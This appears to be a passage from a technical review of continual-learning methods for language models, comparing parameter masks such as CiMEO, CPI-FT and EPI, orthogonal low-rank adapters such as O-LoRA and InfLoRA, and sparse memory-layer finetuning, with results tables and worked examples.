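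The results also cast doubt on the idea that masks work by giving each task its own weights. Wang, Zhang and Zheng measured the correlation between forgetting and the overlap of different tasks' masks. It was 0.01 for the Fisher score and −0.04 for the second score. They take this as a sign that PIECE can handle many tasks, but if separate weights prevented the forgetting, more overlap should have meant more forgetting.

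### Locating functional subnetworks

In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang, Zhu and colleagues choose masks by the kind of thinking an instruction calls for. Their method, CiMEO, uses the six categories of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education: memory, understanding, application, analysis, evaluation and creation.

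A frozen language model first assigns each instruction to a category. For each category c, CiMEO then asks the model to name the category of sample instructions and averages the absolute gradients over M examples:

A(c) = (1/M) · Σ |∂L/∂θ|.

The weights with the highest scores in each matrix form that category's subnetwork. During training, a classifier assigns each new instruction to a category, and only the weights in the matching subnetwork change. The optimizer stores running averages only for the selected weights, which saves memory. At test time, the model uses all its weights.

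The subnetworks overlapped by less than 0.002%. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of specialized regions but caution that it doesn't prove the regions function independently. Very sparse masks overlap little even if they are random. Two random masks that each select 0.4% of the weights share, on average, only 0.0016% of all weights. The scores also come from naming an instruction's category, which may use different weights from carrying out the instruction.

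After training on 1.4 million instructions with CiMEO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 38.92% over five benchmarks covering programming, Chinese examinations and mathematics. The model averaged 26.86% before this training, 24.23% with full fine-tuning and 38.20% with LoRA-FA, which trains only one of LoRA's two matrices. It averaged 25.95% with a random mask and 27.36% with a mask of the weights with the smallest gradients.

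Nearly half of CiMEO's gain over the untouched model came from CMMLU, a multiple-choice test in Chinese. The untouched model scored 0.02% on this test, although guessing among four options would give about 25%, so it must have failed to answer in the expected form. CiMEO's 28.85% is only slightly better than guessing. Without CMMLU, CiMEO still averages 41.4%, against 33.6% for the untouched model and 38.6% for the best of the other methods. Most of the remaining gain comes from a Chinese version of HumanEval, where the score rose from about 4% to 25%.

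### Comparisons with random masks

Jiang and colleagues found that training with the random mask often caused little forgetting but also little learning. In their tests, choosing weights by gradient mainly improved learning. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, found that choosing weights by static gradient attribution caused more forgetting, measured by loss, than a random mask of the same density, which fits the same trade-off between learning and forgetting.

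Sun and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-3B on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing in turn. LoRA uses the product of two matrices, B and A, and B starts at zero. The gradient for A is then also zero, so a gradient mask made before training selects weights only from B, while an ordinary random mask selects from both. To make the comparison fair, they trained 10% of B with both masks.

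Between the time the model learned each task and the end of training, the average loss on the first four tasks rose by 0.449 with the gradient mask and by 0.294 with a random mask. The random mask did better in all seven runs. The model fitted each task better at first with the gradient mask but then forgot more. About four fifths of the difference in forgetting came from the medical task.

The results for accuracy were inconclusive. On the medical and legal questions, the two masks showed no statistically clear difference in forgetting, but the 95% confidence interval included an advantage of up to 4.80 points for the gradient mask. Sun and colleagues also chose their mask only once, using 64 general instructions, whereas FGGM computes new scores for every task. Their result therefore doesn't show that FGGM would do worse than a random mask.

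Random freezing can also improve on full fine-tuning. *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a randomly chosen half of the parameters in each round and freezes the other half. After instruction tuning of Llama-2-7B, it averaged 42.9% on six tests of general ability, compared with 41.0% for full fine-tuning. On three tests of factual recall, it averaged 18.1%, compared with 14.7% for full fine-tuning and 22.9% before training. FGGM also did better than plain fine-tuning on both its measures when it froze half the parameters. Its experiments didn't include a random mask, so they don't show how much of that improvement required Fisher scores.

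## Fixed and evolving masks in the fine-tuning of language models

MIGU and FGGM score weights on the new task because the data behind a model's existing abilities are missing. But a developer that fine-tunes a model on several tasks in turn, such as mathematics, code and conversation, has the data for each one, so it can find the weights each task relies on and freeze them before training on the next. PackNet works this way too, but it has to prune the network and needs a forward mask for each task. The methods below use only a gradient mask, so the finished model uses all its weights for every request and needs no task label.

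### Core parameter isolation

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, introduced core parameter isolation fine-tuning (CPI-FT), which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each task for one pass through its data. The 1% of parameters that change most in this probe run are the task's core.
2. Compare the cores using the Jaccard index, which is the number of parameters that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Put tasks with an index of 0.1 or more in the same group, and train on the groups one after another.
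3. Overwrite each task's core in the resulting model with the values from its probe run, and blend the remaining parameters of the different models.
4. Train the merged model briefly on a sample of each group's data in turn, freezing the cores of all earlier groups.

Two random masks that each cover 1% of the parameters have a Jaccard index of about 0.005, so the grouping threshold is twenty times the level expected by chance. The size of a weight's change takes less computation to measure than its Fisher information, and it reflects what training did to the weight. But it is an imperfect measure of importance because Adam rescales each weight's steps, so a weight with small, consistent gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

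The tests used five tasks: mathematical word problems (GSM8K), programming (CodeAlpaca), logic questions (LogiQA), following instructions (Alpaca) and conversation (UltraChat). GPT-4 graded the answers for the last two. With scores converted to a common scale from 0 to 10, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 6.58 after training on all five tasks mixed together, 6.75 with the better of two staged schedules that froze no parameters, and 7.21 with CPI-FT. On three other models, CPI-FT scored 0.61 to 0.68 points higher than mixed training.

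Almost all of this gain remains without the merging step. *DPI* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) groups the tasks and freezes their cores in the same way but doesn't transplant or blend any parameters. Its averages are only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than CPI-FT's on the four models.

Wang and colleagues also measured forgetting directly. They trained LLaMA-2-7B for five passes on GSM8K and then five on Alpaca, without returning to the GSM8K data, and repeated the test in the opposite order. The table shows the changes in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

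| | GSM8K lost during Alpaca | Alpaca gained | Alpaca lost during GSM8K | GSM8K gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Staged fine-tuning | 16.2 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Frozen cores | 5.7 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Freezing the cores removed more than 70% of the forgetting seen with full fine-tuning and reduced new learning by less than 1.5 points. However, the full and staged fine-tuning baselines differ by more than eight points in their losses on GSM8K. This is puzzling because the two should be the same procedure when there are only two tasks in sequence and nothing is frozen.

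Isolation also helped tasks with little data. In another test, Wang and colleagues cut the data for one task at a time to 10% and kept all the data for the others. The task with less data scored 3.8 to 5.6 points higher with isolation than with ordinary mixed training.

CPI-FT needs the data for all tasks before training starts, because it first probes and groups the tasks. It therefore suits a planned series of tasks better than an open-ended one. It also freezes nothing while the model learns the first group, so it doesn't protect the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. These five benchmarks don't test those abilities.

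### Evolving Parameter Isolation

A fixed mask relies on a probe run that starts from the original model. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parameter Importance is Not Static* that such a mask becomes outdated. They argue that weights that help the model learn an answer format may matter early on and then become redundant, while weights used for reasoning may become important only later. Their method, Evolving Parameter Isolation (EPI), therefore keeps choosing new weights to freeze.

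At every step, EPI squares each parameter's gradient g and adds it to a running average:

Sₜ = 0.99 · Sₜ₋₁ + 0.01 · gₜ².

This is a running version of the empirical Fisher information. Every 500 steps, EPI rescales the averages within each layer l,

Î = (S − minₗ) / (maxₗ − minₗ),

where minₗ and maxₗ are the lowest and highest averages in that layer. It then locks the 1% of parameters with the highest rescaled scores in the whole model until it makes the next mask.

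The rescaling matters because gradients can be much larger in some layers than in others. Suppose the averages run from 0 to 100 in one layer and from 0 to 1 in another. A weight with an average of 50 in the first layer gets a score of 0.5, and a weight with an average of 0.9 in the second gets 0.9. Ranking the raw averages would put the first weight far ahead. However, a single extreme value can distort the scores for a whole layer. If another weight in the second layer had an average of 90, the score of the weight with an average of 0.9 would fall from 0.9 to 0.01.

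EPI applies its mask to the final update instead of the gradient:

θ ← θ + (1 − m) · Δ.

Here m is 1 for a locked parameter and 0 for any other, and Δ is the full step computed by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Masking the full step also blocks momentum and weight decay, which can move supposedly frozen weights in HAT. EPI still computes gradients for locked weights, so their scores can fall and a later mask can unlock them.

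In an invented example, one weight's squared gradient averages 8 during a mathematics task and 1 during a conversation task, which begins at step 700. The averages in its layer range from 0 to 10, and a weight needs a rescaled score of at least 0.6 to be in the top 1%.

| Step | Task | Running average S | Rescaled score | State until the next mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | Near 0 | – | Free, because no mask exists yet |
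| 500 | Mathematics | 7.95 | 0.80 | Locked |
| 1,000 | Conversation | 1.34 | 0.13 | Released |

The mask would block an AdamW update of 0.002 at step 600, but the same update at step 1,100 would change the weight by the full 0.002. The mask protects the weight only for the first 300 steps of the conversation task. After that, the weight can change freely, even if the model still depends on it for mathematics.

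With a smoothing factor of 0.99, gradients from before the previous mask carry less than 1% of the average's total weight at each new mask (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Once a task has run for 500 steps, the next mask therefore depends almost entirely on that task's gradients.

EPI doesn't need probe runs or task labels, so it is easier to use than CPI-FT when the next task is unknown. However, it stores one extra number per parameter, which takes 32 GB for a model with eight billion parameters at 32 bits each. Some of this memory might be avoidable, because Adam already keeps a similar running average, which *Fishers for Free?* tested as a substitute for the Fisher information in six applications.

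### Results on four models

Lin and colleagues tested EPI on the five tasks used for CPI-FT, with newer models. They trained for three passes and averaged the results over three runs. These are the average scores on the scale from 0 to 10:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on mixed tasks | 7.32 | 7.05 | 7.55 | 7.78 |
| Stages with random groups | 7.44 | 7.17 | 7.67 | 7.90 |
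| Stages grouped by subject | 7.48 | 7.21 | 7.71 | 7.97 |
| Fixed mask | 7.68 | 7.44 | 7.93 | 8.21 |
| EPI | 7.98 | 7.74 | 8.23 | 8.57 |

LLaMA-3-8B reached 55.6% accuracy on GSM8K with full fine-tuning, 59.2% with the fixed mask and 61.8% with EPI. EPI also scored highest on the other four tasks. The paper reports standard deviations of the averages for two models, and these were between 0.03 and 0.07, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

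The paper doesn't give the formula for the common scale. Dividing the percentages by ten and averaging all five results gives 6.07 for full fine-tuning, 6.31 for the fixed mask and 6.57 for EPI on LLaMA-3-8B. These averages are lower than the published ones, but the order is the same.

Mixed training does not usually come last. In most of the experiments on PackNet, HAT and SPG, joint training was close to the best result. Lin and colleagues used a uniform mixture of the five datasets, and a better-chosen mixture might have been a stronger baseline. The results also come from closely connected groups. Liang is an author of the papers on CPI-FT, DPI and EPI, and the first two report identical baseline scores, so the results are not independent replications.

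### How much to freeze

With EPI, the average score peaks when 1% of parameters are locked, on both LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Locking 0.5% protects too little, and locking 2% or more starts to restrict learning. Liu and colleagues varied the size of each task's fixed core from 0.1% to 10% and found the best results at around 0.5% to 1%.

The appendix to the EPI paper gives a similar sweep for a fixed mask on LLaMA-3-8B. The last two rows show the score on UltraChat, which comes late in training and therefore shows how well the model can still learn:

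| Share frozen | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask, average score | 7.59 | 7.68 | 7.42 | 7.12 |
| Fixed mask, UltraChat | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| EPI, UltraChat | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

With 5% of the weights frozen, the fixed mask does worse than full fine-tuning, which scored 7.32 on average and 8.1 on UltraChat. EPI loses less than the fixed mask at this level, probably because it can release weights that the current task needs.

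FGGM could freeze half of a model's parameters and still beat plain fine-tuning on the new tasks, probably because of which weights it leaves free. It trains the weights that score highest on the new task, while a fixed mask freezes those that earlier tasks changed most. If several tasks depend on the same weights, freezing even a few per cent of them can obstruct learning.

None of the three papers on CPI-FT, DPI and EPI compares its mask with a random mask of the same size. Freezing a random 1% of the weights would probably do very little, but the comparison would show how much the choice of weights matters.

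### How much comes from rescaling

The comparison between 7.68 and 7.98 changes two things at once, because the fixed mask in the main experiment doesn't rescale scores within each layer. Lin and colleagues also tested the two changes separately:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Fixed mask with rescaling | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Evolving mask without rescaling | 7.83 | 8.35 |
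| Evolving mask with rescaling (EPI) | 7.98 | 8.57 |

On LLaMA-3-8B, rescaling alone produces about half of the gain (0.14 of 0.30 points). The fair comparison for an evolving mask is therefore with the rescaled fixed mask, which it outperforms by 0.16 points on LLaMA-3-8B and 0.21 points on Gemma-2-9B.

A second comparison makes these differences less certain. Lin and colleagues also tested a version of EPI on LLaMA-3-8B that ranks the raw scores of all parameters together. As described, this version should be the same as the evolving mask without rescaling, but it scored 7.71 instead of 7.83. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is almost as large as the effect of rescaling or of updating the mask. If 7.71 is the right figure, updating an unscaled mask adds only 0.03 points.

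In the same comparison, locking an equal quota of weights in every layer scored 7.82. EPI's combination of rescaled scores and a single ranking for the whole model did better, which supports protecting some layers more than others.

The running average matters about as much as rescaling or updating the mask. Scoring weights by their latest gradients alone lowered the result from 7.98 to 7.81, and a smoothing factor of 0.9 gave 7.90. The interval between masks had a smaller effect. Making a new mask every 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps gave 7.92, 7.98, 7.95 and 7.89. Even the longest interval gave a higher result than the rescaled fixed mask.

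### What the changing masks measure

Lin and colleagues compared EPI's later masks on LLaMA-3-8B with its initial mask. They report the Jaccard index, which is lower than the share of parameters that two masks have in common. If two masks of 1,000 parameters share 618, together they contain 1,382 different parameters, and the index is 618/1,382, or 44.7%. The second row of the table converts the published figures in this way:

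| Training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index with the initial mask | 78.3% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 44.7% |
| Share of the initial mask still present | 88% | 77% | 68% | 62% |

For masks of equal size, the final index implies that training replaced about 38% of the initially protected parameters. The paper incorrectly concludes that it replaced more than half. The change was still substantial, and it was concentrated near the output. On average, 41.2% of mask entries flipped in the top eight layers, compared with 12.3% in the lowest eight.

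The change in the mask may not reflect a drift in importance, because the model learned the tasks in stages and the early and late masks come from gradients on different tasks. Lin and colleagues also compared the most important 1% of parameters for different tasks and found Jaccard indices of 0.31 for GSM8K and CodeAlpaca, 0.42 for GSM8K and LogiQA, and 0.28 for CodeAlpaca and LogiQA. The initial and final masks, with an index of 0.447, were more alike than any of these pairs, so the change of task could explain the whole difference even if no weight became less important to the task that first used it. Tracking the mask during a long run on a single task would distinguish between the two explanations.

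All three indices are well above CPI-FT's grouping threshold of 0.1, so its rule would put the three tasks in one group and would not freeze any task's core to protect it from the other two. CPI-FT's own indices may be lower, though, because it scores parameters by how much they change.

### Whether released weights still matter to old tasks

Lin and colleagues justify their score with the same Taylor expansion as EWC, in which the harm from changing a weight depends on the curvature of the old tasks' loss. But EPI computes its running average from the current training loss. EWC measures the Fisher information on the old task and keeps it, whereas after 500 steps of a new task, the old task's gradients contribute almost nothing to EPI's average. A weight can then drop out of the top 1% and be released because the current task doesn't use it, even if the old task's loss is still highly sensitive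 to it and the derivation implies that it should be protected.

The appendix offers some evidence against this concern. At three stages of training, Lin and colleagues added small random changes to a sample of LLaMA-3-8B's parameters and measured the effect on the loss for a batch of old-task examples. This effect correlated with EPI's score at 0.72 early in training, 0.75 in the middle and 0.73 late. The current gradients therefore carry information about old tasks, which makes sense if some weights matter to many tasks.

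A correlation over a broad sample doesn't establish what happens to the weights that EPI releases, though, because they are a small and unusual group whose scores were once high and are now lower. A more direct test would change only those weights and compare the harm to old tasks with the harm from changing weights that stayed locked. The paper also doesn't report how well the fixed scores predict the same old-task losses. If they predict them as well as EPI's scores do, the correlations are no reason to update the mask.

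### Old-task scores and forgetting ratios

The appendix reports one forgetting ratio per task, defined as the drop from the initial score to the score after later training, divided by the initial score. It doesn't give each old task's score after every stage, so it can't show whether performance fell when EPI released particular weights. The average ratios are:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2-7B |
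|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.44% | 8.66% | 10.04% |
| Fixed mask | 5.14% | 4.74% | 5.66% |
| EPI | 4.66% | 4.14% | 4.66% |

Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from using a mask at all, and updating the mask adds 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Some of the ratios are hard to interpret. Full fine-tuning trains on all the tasks together, so it has no obvious point at which to measure an initial score. The paper also gives forgetting ratios for both of the final tasks, Alpaca and UltraChat, although no task follows the last one.

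The ratios also make it possible to estimate how well the model performed just after learning a task, by dividing its final score by one minus the forgetting ratio. For GSM8K on LLaMA-3-8B, this gives:

| | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting ratio | Implied accuracy just after learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with random groups | 56.9 | 9.7% | 63.0 |
| Stages grouped by subject | 57.4 | 8.9% | 63.0 |
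| Fixed mask | 59.2 | 6.1% | 63.0 |
| EPI | 61.8 | 5.3% | 65.3 |

If the two sets of figures come from the same runs, the fixed mask's whole advantage over staged training comes from forgetting less. Reduced forgetting explains little of EPI's advantage over the fixed mask, because about 2.2 of the 2.6 points were already there before training on other tasks began. The same calculation gives 2.4 of 2.8 points on Gemma-2-9B and 2.1 of 2.7 on Qwen2-7B.

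EPI's early lead on GSM8K is difficult to explain because the forgetting experiment trains on GSM8K first, and EPI locks nothing before step 500. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so three passes in batches of 64 take about 350 steps. During those steps, EPI should be identical to ordinary fine-tuning. The main results may come from a different task order or from longer training. This is unclear from the paper's description, but scores for every task after every stage would resolve it.

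### Freezing or training the highest-scoring weights

EPI and FGGM use almost the same score, based on the current task's squared gradients, but EPI freezes the highest-scoring weights and FGGM trains them. Methods that use probe runs also make opposite choices. TRACE (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, finds each task's core by combining the size of the weight changes in a one-pass probe run with the Fisher information. It then trains only the new task's core, but later tasks can change the same weights if their cores include them.

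| Method | Where the scores come from | Treatment of the highest-scoring weights |
|---|---|---|
| CPI-FT and DPI | Probe runs on earlier tasks | Frozen in all later stages |
| EPI | Recent training steps | Frozen until the next mask |
| FGGM | The new task, before training | Trained |
| TRACE (the method) | A probe run on the new task | Trained |

CPI-FT has the simplest rationale, because it freezes the weights that its scores link to earlier tasks. FGGM and TRACE train only the weights most useful for the new task. EPI freezes the weights with the largest gradients on the current task, which could protect old tasks that share important weights with it. This could also slow training overall and reduce overfitting, which would help explain why most of EPI's lead seems to come from better learning.

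A mask can change during training while its scores still come from the ability it is meant to protect. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIFO, a method that alternates between reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives rewards for correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates solutions from a stronger model or a person. After each reinforcement phase, MIFO measures how far the parameters moved and combines this with a record of earlier phases. During the next supervised phase, it freezes the parameters that moved most by this combined measure, then releases them all when reinforcement learning resumes.

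Yuan and colleagues chose this direction because supervised training changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did, and losing some of those changes hurt performance less. When they undid a random half of the changes from reinforcement learning, average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9%. Undoing half of the changes from supervised training lowered it only from 29.3% to 28.4%. MIFO also restricts supervised training to difficult problems and uncertain tokens, so its overall results don't measure the effect of the mask alone. But its release of weights has a clearer justification than EPI's, because MIFO frees a weight after the training that could have overwritten it has ended.

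## Putting new knowledge in separate parameters: low-rank adapters and memory slots

The masks in the last two sections divide up a language model's existing weights. A developer can instead freeze those weights and train new parameters, as progressive networks do by adding a column for each task. Whole columns would be far too large for a language model, so the added parameters have to be small, as in low-rank adapters, or sit in a large table from which the model reads only a few entries at a time.

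### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. For an input x, the layer computes

Wx + BAx.

A has r rows and reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The rank r is usually small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. After training, one can add BA to W, which gives a single weight matrix of the original size.

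Freezing W doesn't prevent forgetting, because the adapter affects the output for every input, including inputs unrelated to the new task. Training the same adapter on a second task also overwrites what it learned on the first. Using a new adapter for each task avoids this. If the model also receives the task label, it can switch off the other adapters, which gives the same guarantee as PackNet's forward masks. Forgetting is harder to prevent when the model gets no label and has to run all its adapters at once.

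### O-LoRA: separate directions for each task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA for this case. It trains a new adapter for each task, keeps the earlier ones frozen but active, and adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖², summed over the earlier tasks i.

Each row of A is a direction in the space of the layer's inputs. The entries of AᵢAₜᵀ are dot products between the rows of an old adapter and those of the new one, so the penalty is zero when every old row is at right angles to every new row. The method assumes that an adapter's directions approximate the gradients of the task it was trained on. If so, there is no need to store old gradients or examples. The paper's formula puts the penalized matrix on the output side of the adapter, while later papers describe it as the input side, but in both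 versions the penalty covers only one of the adapter's two matrices.

The main experiment used T5-large on sequences of four and fifteen text classification tasks, without task labels at test time. The table shows final average accuracy in per cent. LFPT5, the strongest earlier method without task labels, trains a set of input vectors that also generate examples of old tasks for replay.

| | Four tasks | Fifteen tasks |
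|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| LFPT5 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Using a new adapter for each task produced most of the gain over a single adapter, and the penalty added another eight or nine points. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions and then on the four tasks. With a single adapter, the model's score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 37.5% to 23.3%, which is no better than guessing. With O-LoRA, it fell only to 33.6%.

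These results made O-LoRA a standard baseline, but the score for full fine-tuning was misleadingly low because the paper used a high learning rate. Du and colleagues later found that rate very harmful when they tested MIGU. At a lower rate, their plain fine-tuning matched O-LoRA on the four tasks and came within about a point of it on the fifteen tasks.

O-LoRA had mixed results in more recent tests of feature protection by Ning and colleagues. With Gemma-2 on the eight TRACE tasks, it had the highest final score of any method, 0.627, far above unprotected training and ahead of the best method that stores old internal states, at 0.565. With Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over unprotected training was much smaller, 0.602 against 0.556. On the ten biomedical tasks, it scored 0.509, only slightly above unprotected training, because it learned the tasks less well initially. Its average score just after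 training on each task was 0.576, compared with 0.667 for the unprotected model.

### Why adapters at right angles still interfere

Suppose a layer receives the input (2, 1) on task 1 and (3, 4) on task 2. The first adapter has A₁ = (1, 0) and the second has A₂ = (0, 1). These are at right angles, so O-LoRA's penalty is zero. Task 2 requires the output to rise by 2. A₂ reduces (3, 4) to 4, so B₂ must be 0.5. But A₂ isn't at right angles to task 1's input, which it reduces to 1, so the second adapter also adds 0.5 to task 1's output.

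A forward mask could switch off the second adapter for task 1, but only if the task label is available and the adapters have not been merged into W. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives the exact size of the disturbance to task 1, which depends on how large the update is in each input direction and how far the old inputs extend in that direction. Even a low-rank update can therefore do great harm if it lies along the old inputs, while a high-rank update does none if it avoids them.

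The disturbance also spreads from layer to layer. When an adapter changes one layer's output, the next layer receives inputs it never received when the model learned task 1, so its output changes even if its weights do not. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) also points out that O-LoRA leaves the B matrices unconstrained, so two adapters can still change an output in the same direction even if their A matrices are perfectly orthogonal.

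In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, with a new rank-16 adapter for each. They then asked questions that required applying the first nineteen facts or combining them with other knowledge. The penalty cut the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty, 44.4% without it and 45.6% when they merged each adapter into the weights. These differences over three runs are too small to show a benefit.

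The penalty had little overlap to remove. Qwen3-4B's layers take 2,560 inputs, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space that size overlap by 16/2,560 on average, or about 0.006. Adapters trained without the penalty were already almost as separate as random ones, yet the model still failed more than half the questions. The training text had a much larger effect. After the last fact, accuracy on earlier facts was 46% when every fact came with 24 varied examples, but 1% when the training repeated a single statement of each fact. O'Neill and colleagues add that repetition changed the weights more, which may explain part of the gap.

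Work on merging separately trained adapters raises the same doubt. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced the merged updates to be strictly orthogonal and found that their meanings still did not separate. *PermDoRA* (2026) merged adapters for different subjects in Llama-3.1-8B and found that small changes in the angles between adapters did not improve the merged model's answers. The paper suggests that most of the interference arises in the nonlinear processing that all the adapters share.

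### InfLoRA: choosing the directions in advance

Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, deal with the problem in the numerical example by keeping each new adapter away from the old tasks' inputs. The gradient of a linear layer's weights always lies in the directions of the layer's inputs, so a record of those directions can replace the old data. InfLoRA has five steps for each new task:

1. Run the new task's data through the model and collect the inputs H to each layer that will have an adapter.
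2. Remove the part of H that lies in the directions M used by earlier tasks: Ĥ = H − MMᵀH.
3. Take the r strongest directions of what remains as the rows of A.
4. Freeze A and train only B.
5. Add the new task's input directions to M and merge the adapter into the weights.

In the example, M contains the direction of task 1's input, (2, 1). The part of task 2's input (3, 4) that lies in this direction is 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 2). If we ignore scale and set A₂ = (−1, 2), A₂ maps task 2's input to −3 + 8 = 5, so B₂ = 0.4 gives the required change of 2. A₂ maps task 1's input to −2 + 2 = 0, so the adapter has no effect on task 1, whatever the value of B₂.

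Liang and Li used an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and divided ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of 200 classes, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The model received no task label. They also tested adapters that met only one of the two requirements, or neither:

| Final accuracy (%) | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| Directions of the new task's inputs | 57.9 | 40.7 |
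| Directions that avoid the old tasks' inputs | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Both (InfLoRA) | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Best earlier method | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| Joint training | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the old tasks' input directions. Following the new task's inputs without avoiding the old ones works worse than choosing directions at random, probably because images from different tasks resemble each other and so produce inputs in similar directions.

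The space of free directions shrinks with every task, as PackNet's pool of free weights does. A layer with 2,560 inputs has room for 160 mutually orthogonal adapters of rank 16, but a task's inputs can occupy many more than 16 directions. InfLoRA slows this shrinkage by recording the old directions only approximately, which leaves more room for learning but lets some of each update affect the old tasks. With 20 tasks, InfLoRA finished ten points below joint training.

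### Memory layers

An adapter changes the output for every input with a component along its directions. A memory layer limits the effect of an update differently, by using only a small part of its parameters for any given input. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) developed a version that scales to very large tables, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) expanded it to millions of entries.

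The layer contains N slots, each with a key and a value. Both are vectors of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer goes through these steps:

1. Turn the token's internal state x into a query q.
2. Compute the dot product of q with the keys and select the k slots with the highest results, called I.
3. Convert those results into weights that sum to one: s = softmax(K_I q).
4. Add up the selected values with these weights: y = sV_I.

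A further step scales y according to x and converts it to the size the next layer expects. If k is 2 and the best slots have dot products of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If their values are 10 and −4, their weighted sum is about 6.2. The other slots contribute nothing to this token's output.

Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow. Product keys avoid this by splitting the query in half and matching each half against its own list of 1,024 half-keys. The two lists combine into 1,024² keys, or about a million, but the layer gets the same result as a full search with only 2,048 half-length comparisons and a quick search among the best combinations.

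The lookup works like a forward mask that depends on the input, so it needs no task label. If training changes only the values in one memory layer, the model's output stays exactly the same for any text that uses none of the changed slots. But many slots are used for all kinds of text, and changing those would affect almost every output.

### Choosing slots by TF-IDF

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a paper from Meta, therefore add a gradient mask. In each training step, it lets only a few slots change, namely those that the current batch uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. They rank slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

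score(i) = c(i)/C · log[(|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch accesses slot i, C is the total number of accesses in the batch, |B| is the number of background batches, and b(i) is the number of background batches that access slot i. The background consists of 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large collection of web text that represents the model's pretraining data. The background counts are fixed and can be stored with the model.

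Suppose a batch makes 10,000 accesses:

| | Accesses in this batch | Background batches that use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 40 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.004 · log(1,001/11) = 0.0180 |
| Slot B | 200 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.02 · log(1,001/991) = 0.0002 |

Slot B has five times as many accesses, but slot A's score is about 90 times higher. Slot B probably helps with something general, such as grammar, and changing it would put that at risk.

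The method trains the values of the t highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. All the slots that the lookup selects still contribute to the output. Like MIGU, the method makes a new mask for each batch and doesn't require labeled task boundaries. It needs background text that resembles what the model should retain, but this can come from a public source.

### Learning a thousand facts

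Lin and colleagues used a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the version with memory, a pool of one million slots replaces the feed-forward network in layer 12. They took 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection, rewrote them as statements and taught them to the model one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Each step updated 500 slots, or 0.05% of the pool.

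Forgetting here means a drop in F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the reference answer. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

These drops are relative to a low starting score. The F1 score was 0.14 in some control runs with very small learning rates, which seem to have left the model unchanged. If 0.14 was the original score, full fine-tuning lowered it to about 0.015 and LoRA to about 0.04. The model with memory started somewhat higher.

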